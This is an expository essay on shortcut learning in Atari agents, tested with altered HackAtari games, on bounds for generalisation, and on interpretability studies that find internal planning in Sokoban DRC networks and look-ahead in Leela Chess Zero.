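Importance maps for the PPO and DQN agents had highlighted all three moving objects, the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible basis for playing Pong. The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle, but they couldn't show that the agent was unable to return the ball without it.

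When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the concept agent's inputs and retrained it, it learned to play both the ordinary game and the one with the invisible opponent. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 when it had all inputs, so the shortcut hadn't brought any advantage. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't depend on the opponent. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree could not have learned this shortcut because its inputs left out the opponent's paddle, yet it scored a perfect 21.

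An agent that used only the shortcut of matching the opponent's height would return many balls but win few points. To get past the opponent, the player usually has to hit the ball with one of the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle, which sends it off at a steep angle. The winning agents must therefore also have some way of aiming, which may be a constant offset or something more complicated.

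### Games that become easier

The invisible opponent comes from HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. HackAtari changes a game by editing the console's working memory while the game runs. For example, if one byte holds a paddle's vertical position, writing the same number to that byte on every frame keeps the paddle still. The rest of the game runs normally, and the console draws the changed screen.

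In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used HackAtari to test agents, with their weights fixed, on simplified versions of the games they had trained on. They evaluated agents on 17 games and compared them with people on 15. The preprint gives the number of human participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. The right figure is probably 128, because according to an appendix, 160 people took part and the analysis included 128 of them.

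People coped well with the simplified games, while many agents did much worse than in the originals. Agents trained with IMPALA, a method that trains a deep network on experience from many copies of a game at once, lost over half their score in 10 of the 15 games. Decision trees based on concepts lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15.

In one altered version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which should make it easier to beat. But the PPO agent's score fell from 18 in the original game to −15, close to the minimum of −21, while the IMPALA agent's fell only from 9 to 6.

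Many deep agents therefore depend on details that people can do without, but not every Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle. The preprint's main text and appendix give different encoders for the PPO agents, so it is hard to tell whether the difference between PPO and IMPALA comes from the network or the training method. Beylier and colleagues kept the architecture the same and found that the training method alone can determine whether a Breakout agent depends on the colour of the bricks.

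An agent can lose a smaller percentage of its score than another and still play the altered game worse. For example, an agent that falls from 1,000 to 450 loses 55%, and one that falls from 400 to 300 loses 25%, but the first still scores higher. The comparison between trees and deep networks therefore measures how well each agent keeps its own score, not which one plays the altered game best.

An agent can fail at a version of a game that is easier for people because that version is unfamiliar, even if the agent hasn't learned a shortcut. Delfosse and Blüml mention agents that fail to cross a road with no moving cars. Suppose an agent has learned to step out just after a car passes. This rule is sensible on a busy road, and it relies on the cars, which are the relevant thing to watch. If the cars stop, the agent waits forever. A person would soon notice and change strategy, but an agent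 with fixed weights has only the strategies it learned in training, unless it has some form of memory that lets it adapt.

### What a failure can reveal about the policy

An agent that fails when a cue changes was not necessarily computing something simple. A reduced version of Pong shows why. If the ball, the opponent's paddle and the player's paddle each have 10 possible heights, there are 1,000 combinations. When the opponent is always level with the ball during training, at most 100 of these occur, and training doesn't directly constrain what the agent does in the other 900. With three actions to choose from, there are 3⁹⁰⁰ policies that behave identically in training, a number with 430 digits.

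One of these policies moves towards the opponent's height. Another is a lookup table with correct entries for the 100 familiar combinations and arbitrary entries for the rest. A third might be a function with thousands of linear pieces that happens to give the right answers whenever the opponent is level with the ball. All three play perfectly in training and can fail badly when the opponent stops moving, but only the first is a simple rule.

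The agent's behaviour in the altered game would help to distinguish an agent that follows the opponent from one with arbitrary responses. If the opponent freezes at height 7, an agent that follows it should move its paddle to height 7 and stay there, while an agent with arbitrary responses should move erratically. Both would lose the game, so their scores would not distinguish them. The concept agent's tree shows that it compares the positions of the two paddles. For the PPO and DQN agents, a score at the level of random play shows that they needed the opponent's paddle, but not how they used it.

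CoinRun, a platform game with buzzsaws and lava, provides a more informative example. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues recount that when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents went to the end of the level instead of to the coin. The agents still behaved coherently, and their behavior fits a simple description, "go to the end." But that describes only where they were going. They also had to get past the obstacles, and that part of the policy could be simple or complicated.

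Playing well after a game is altered isn't evidence that an agent's policy is complex either. "Move up if the ball is higher than the paddle" and "move up if the opponent is higher than the paddle" each take two weights, +1 and −1, and differ only in which height gets the +1. The concept agent with the opponent removed used the same method and the same kind of tree as the one that failed. Whether an agent relies on the right feature is therefore largely separate from how simple its decision is.

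Results on altered games also don't settle claim (c), that the network does not search through possible futures. An agent could plan several steps ahead using an internal model in which the opponent always follows the ball. When the opponent stops doing so, the model's predictions would be wrong and the agent's plans would fail. An agent that merely reacts would also fail in this game, with a similar score.

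Finally, hiding an object both removes a source of information and produces a screen that the network has never processed. The network might fail because its later layers respond badly to unfamiliar activations, even if the missing object had little effect on the decision. The version of Pong in which the opponent stops moving is a cleaner test in this respect, since each object looks normal and only the combination of positions is new. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 in that version, which makes it more likely that the agents used the opponent's position.

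### Whether smaller policies generalise better

If agents fail because they fit the peculiarities of their training games, a smaller policy might do better, because it can represent fewer peculiarities. There is a standard mathematical version of this argument. Suppose that an agent trains on m levels drawn independently at random from a large collection, that scores run from 0 to 1, and that training can choose among N different policies. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy's average score over the whole collection is further below its average on the training levels than

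√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The guaranteed gap is smaller when there are fewer possible policies, N. If each weight takes 32 bits, a network with w weights has at most 2³²ʷ settings, so ln N is at most about 22.2w. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, a controller with 282 weights would need about 313,000 training levels, treating its encoder as fixed. The Nature CNN, with 1.69 million weights, would need about 1.9 billion.

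These numbers are upper limits, and in practice large networks need far fewer levels. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agents completed nearly all new levels when trained on 10,000 levels, but did much worse when trained on only 100. The networks had the same number of weights, so the variety of the training levels caused the difference.

In earlier experiments on CoinRun, reported in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) found that deeper convolutional networks did better on unseen levels, although one might expect networks with more weights to generalise worse. Several standard forms of regularisation also helped. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights or by switching off random units during training (dropout).

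In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on one setting of an Atari game and tested it on others, using the alternative modes and difficulty levels built into many cartridges. The agents had specialised in the setting they trained on, and dropout and a penalty on large weights helped them learn features that carried over better. So limiting what a network learns can improve generalisation without reducing the number of weights. A large network with regularisation may learn a simpler function than a small one without it.

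A more serious limitation for altered games is that the mathematical guarantee covers only new levels from the same collection as the training levels. The rule that follows the opponent's paddle has two weights and will work equally well in the next thousand games of ordinary Pong, but it fails when the opponent stops moving, because that situation was never in the collection. A small policy can therefore generalise perfectly in the formula's sense and still depend entirely on a shortcut. Selecting for simplicity would not favour following the ball over following the opponent, since both rules are equally simple.

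Distillation wouldn't necessarily help either. A small student model learns from screens recorded while its teacher plays the ordinary game, where the ball and the opponent move together. Even if the teacher follows the ball, the student can match almost all of the teacher's choices by following the opponent.

The decision trees in the HackAtari tests differ from deep networks in more than size, which weakens what looks like the best evidence for small policies. The trees receive a list of objects, so a change in the background can't affect them unless it changes the list. In the nine games above, the inputs the researchers selected also left out colours, which protects an agent from any change of colour. The trees' smaller losses may come from these inputs rather than from having few nodes. The trees do need good inputs. When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues removed the relations between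 objects, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while small neural networks with the same inputs did noticeably worse only in Seaquest. Trees can only approximate these relations, which a network can compute from the remaining inputs.

An agent that is given a list of objects can still fail when the behaviour of those objects changes. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues' poster about the collection, *HackAtari*, contrasts deep agents with "adaptive neurosymbolic agents", which combine learning with explicit concepts or rules. The later results are less clear-cut. The concept-based trees lost at least 30% in 6 of the 15 games, and in Pong the concept agent with all inputs fell to random play, as the deep agents did. Its tree relied on the wrong object even though its inputs included the ball's exact position.

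Choosing the right inputs seems to matter more than having a small policy, and in Pong a person made that choice. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate it. Their concepts are yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether a paddle is to one side of a given position. From a large set of these, their algorithm picks a small number k so that situations with the same answers have similar action values. If ε is the largest remaining difference in value between two such situations, the best policy based on the chosen concepts loses at most

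2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall, where γ is the discount factor. The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, it allows a loss of 20, nearly half the range of scores in Pong. In experiments, though, the algorithm recovered sets of concepts that people had chosen by hand, and performed at least as well.

Raman and colleagues' criterion would probably not have prevented the shortcut in Pong. Their algorithm evaluates concepts using situations recorded while an agent plays the training game. In those recordings, the opponent's height is almost as good as the ball's height at separating situations that call for different moves, so both would count as relevant. Showing that an agent can return the ball without using the opponent's height would require knowledge of Pong's rules, or data in which the opponent and the ball move separately.

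To test the effect of size directly, researchers could take networks that differ only in their number of weights, train them on the same game with the same inputs and method until they reach the same score, and then compare them on altered versions. The scores need to match first because if a small network never learned to play well, its score has less room to fall. Varying the training games would also help, for instance by having Pong's opponent sometimes stand still. If both small and large networks then learned to follow the ball, the shortcut would have come from the training data rather than the network's size.

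## Agents found to plan internally

An agent that plans and an agent that only reacts can fail the same altered game with the same score, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for agents that play Sokoban, and found networks that plan a route, abandon it if a wall blocks it, and try another. This is the strongest evidence against claim (c), that the network does not search through possible futures.

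### A game with little to recognise

In the usual version of Sokoban, the player moves around an 8 × 8 grid with walls and must push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable long before it ends. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level quickly as levels get larger.

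The best-known agent for this game is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, for 96 in total, and each channel stores one number per square. The layers update their memory mainly through small convolutional filters, or kernels, that combine the values at a square with those at its eight neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, which amounts to nine layers in sequence. It carries its memory over to the next move. It learns only from reward, and its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure.

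In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained a DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels. Its input labels every square as one of seven types, such as wall, box or empty target, so the network does not have to recognise them. If deep networks mainly did recognition, a very small part of this one should be enough to solve the levels.

The agent's behaviour already suggested planning. Bush and colleagues built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box and target at the entrance. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns a reward at once but blocks the corridor. The agent did better if it had to stand still for a few steps first, which gave the network time to update its memory. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14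 squares long. A search that works back from the far end would need more time for a longer corridor, while a fixed rule about entrances would not.

### Reading the plan from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores its plan as a map. They trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever will
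- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever will

Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. A probe that reads the 32 activations at a single square has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, and one that also reads the eight surrounding squares has 1,440. For comparison, similar probes read the raw observation instead of the activations. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the five answers, at the layer where the probe scored highest.

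| Prediction | Squares read | From the agent's memory | From the raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent's steps | 9 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

Beating a probe on the raw observation of a single square is a weak test, because that observation only identifies what is on the square. When the probes use nine squares instead, the raw-observation probe improves a lot, while the probe on the agent's memory barely changes. The network therefore seems to store what it will do at a square in the activations for that square.

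Another set of probes, with 10,240 weights each, predicted which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. They did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation. The agent therefore seems to represent its plan as directions marked on the squares of the board rather than as a list of moves.

The arrows change in ways that are hard to explain by fixed habits, though such habits could also make a reactive agent's future predictable. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few passes later, they showed it taking a longer route that kept the level solvable. In other levels, they first showed two boxes going to the same target, then one of them going elsewhere. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows by the end more closely matched what it eventually did.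 They formed routes between boxes and targets even on boards with no agent.

These examples come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed for the purpose. The agent didn't always revise its plan when it should have. If a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it sometimes kept to the longer one.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent acts on the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them. For each possible answer, a probe has a vector w of 32 weights, which it multiplies with the activations g at a square to score that answer. Replacing g with

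g′ = g + w

raises the score by ‖w‖², so it should write the corresponding arrow into the network's memory.

The researchers made 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 where the routes were for the agent and 200 where they were for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added vectors representing "never" to the agent's activations for squares along the short route, and a vector representing a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level using the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size.

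| Level type | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path for the agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Long path for the agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Long path for the agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Long route for a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Long route for a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Long route for a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, probably because any disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. Their success varied widely from one vector to the next. The probe vectors still did better in every layer, though the results would have looked stronger than they are without this control. The agent still finished the level, so the edits redirected it without breaking its ability to play.

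### How local filters build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network makes its plan. Their DRC had the same three layers and three passes but trained for longer, on small colour images with one pixel per square. They didn't need probes to find the arrows, because individual channels already held them. For example, one channel is active wherever the agent will push a box down.

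| What the channels hold | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Future steps of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

The first three rows add up to 59 path channels. To test whether the agent relies on them to remember its plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels carried over from the previous step. The channels could still respond to the current board, but they could no longer keep a plan from one move to the next. The share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Since erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37 regardless of what they hold, they also tested 37 random path channels, and the solve rate fell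 by 41.3%.

They then read the kernels that connect the channels, and found that the network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent place the first arrows next to them.
2. Other kernels copy each arrow to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route goes straight on unless something stops it.
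3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route from growing through them.
4. The copying kernels also carry negative values back along a route that has hit an obstacle, and this erases its last few steps.
5. If two arrows compete for one square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.
6. A few channels pick out the arrow at the agent's own square, which determines the next action.

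A simplified example with a single row of six squares shows how the two ends of a route meet. The box is on square 1 and the target is on square 6, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. Let a 1 mean "push right from here". The first 1s appear on the box's square and next to the target, giving (1,0,0,0,1,0). At each update, every square takes the largest value among itself and its direct neighbours, except that the target's square stays at 0. One update gives (1,1,0,1,1,0), and a second completes the route, giving (1,1,1,1,1,0). Starting from the box alone would take four updates. The real kernels add up weighted values instead of taking the largest, but they also extend the route one square at a time.

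Taufeeque and colleagues followed the erasing step on a 20 × 20 level. The route growing back from the target went straight through a junction and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall, the dead end faded, and the route turned at the junction and reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the dead end didn't fade and the planned route ran through the wall. In a repeat of this test on cases from 512 levels, making the negative value positive stopped the neighbouring arrow from fading 85% of the time in channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in channels for near-future moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in those channels, such as settling competition between arrows.

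The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, although the strength of the arrows doesn't reflect a route's length. A short route tends to join up first and then suppress the others. To check this, the researchers started the network with two partial routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, it chose the shorter.

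This account also explains a failure on large boards. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, and its arrows faded after 10 to 15 squares. If the kernels copy arrows too weakly, strengthening them should help. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's memory by a constant, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level that it had failed before. The main text of their paper gives the constant as 1.4, but the more detailed appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct.

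Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what the remaining 21 channels mean, how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which route it picks. They analysed one network closely and checked four others with an automatic method. All four had path channels and similar copying kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. But all five networks have the same architecture and play the same game.

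### Simple steps and repeated computation

Every step in this procedure is simple. An arrow spreads to the next square, a wall cancels it, or a stronger arrow suppresses a weaker one. The network plans by applying small local filters like these repeatedly, much as repeating the tent function produces a complicated zigzag. Anyone who examined only one layer during one pass would find just the filters and might conclude that the network does nothing complicated.

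Whether this agent counts as simple therefore depends heavily on the measure. The six steps above are a fairly short description, but no small, fixed number of these steps is enough, because a longer route takes more updates to build. This means the agent is not simple in the sense of claim (c). Claim (b), that the features are shallow functions of the image, is also false for this network, because an arrow ten squares from the nearest box depends on walls, targets and other arrows across much of the board.

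Claim (a), that the decision is nearly linear given good features, holds surprisingly well. Once the plan is complete, choosing an action only requires looking up the arrow at the agent's position. The network does this with a dense layer of about 800,000 weights that only works at the training board's size. To run the agent on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this layer with a linear probe from their earlier work, which has 135 weights and predicts the next action with 77.9% accuracy. So a nearly linear last step is not evidence against planning, because the earlier layers may already have done it.

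Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. It could be called a set of path-finding heuristics instead, because the network doesn't play out complete future boards one after another, as UCT does, and Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only parts of a model of how the game works. Bush and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. The intervention results are strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence for evaluation is weaker, since much of it consists of selected examples, but the experiment with walls forced to positive values shows at least one way in which the network rejects a route that can't work. Under either definition, the network does more than compute a single simple transformation of the current board.

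### Planning without recurrence

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because it has a memory cell for each square and repeats its layers. Bush and colleagues also tested networks without some of these advantages. A version with nine layers and one pass per move solved 94.2% of new levels, and one with a single layer and nine passes solved 84.9%. Probes and interventions gave similar results in both, so the repeated passes within a move aren't essential to planning.

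Both versions still have a memory, so a residual network, which has none, is a more informative test. It runs through its layers once per move and consists of 24 blocks, each of which adds the output of two convolutions to its own input. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the 10th block, and those for the agent's steps up to about the 16th, as if the network worked out the boxes' routes before its own. Writing new arrows into the early layers also changed the agent's route. In two of four example levels, the network had found a complete plan by the 10th block. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that many successive layers can serve the same purpose as one repeated layer. The number of steps is then fixed, so such a network can't do more computation for a harder level.

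More detailed evidence comes from the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, which has no recurrence. This chess engine normally combines the network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the network that proposes moves, without the search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it picks a move in one pass. It is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and uses components called attention heads to copy information between squares.

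The researchers looked for signs that Leela represents the move the player will make after the opponent's reply, which is the third move in the sequence. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, since looking ahead is most likely to matter there. Then they changed each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. Finally, they ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the changed position.

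They measured the effect on the log-odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives that move. In one of the middle layers, replacing the activations at the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same at the unrelated square with the largest effect, out of 61, lowered them by only 0.55. The network's first move thus depends on information stored at a square that the player will reach only later.

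Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. Cutting only the connection between those two squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and generally had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy. In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how far it looks depends strongly on the position.

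These results show that a network can look ahead in a single pass, but not that it would learn to do so from reward alone. Leela's network was trained to match how often a tree search had visited each move, so it is closer to the early Atari learners that imitated UCT than to a DQN. The residual network in Sokoban is a more relevant example of learning from reward alone, though researchers have studied it in less detail.

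### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

A network may also look ahead without using the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move Leela would choose after each layer by switching off what the later layers add. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Using selection criteria much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

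The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching, cutting attention connections and probing gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, though the effects of the first two were somewhat smaller. 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play because giving up a piece is usually a mistake. When they steered the network's activations away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

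A general habit can determine the move even in a network proven to look ahead. Finding a planning mechanism doesn't establish how much of an agent's behaviour comes from it. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where simple rules of thumb were likely to fail, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### From puzzles to Atari

In Sokoban and chess, moves that look good now can turn out badly later, so looking ahead can help an agent earn more reward during training. Many Atari games penalize such moves much less. Bush and colleagues also tested a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food in random mazes while ghosts chase it. Probes for where the agent would step in the rest of the game found little, but after some experimentation, the researchers could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. The predicted squares tended to form connected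 paths, often towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. The agent seemed to change its plans more often than in Sokoban. These results are very preliminary, and the researchers report no interventions for this game. Mini PacMan also uses a symbolic grid as input, unlike Atari's Ms. Pac-Man.

None of these studies tested an Atari agent. The Nature CNN has only five layers, so it can perform few repeated steps, but recurrent Atari agents, such as those Greydanus and colleagues examined, have an architecture that limits planning less.

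Bush and colleagues describe how to run the test on Breakout but haven't done so. Researchers would probe for the bricks that the agent will remove with its next ten hits and check whether these predictions gradually form a tunnel through the wall. They would then edit the network's activations to represent a tunnel in a different place and watch where the agent sends the ball. If the agent dug there before any gap had appeared, mere reaction would be a much less likely explanation than it is for the tunnel-digging clusters that Zahavy and colleagues found in a DQN.
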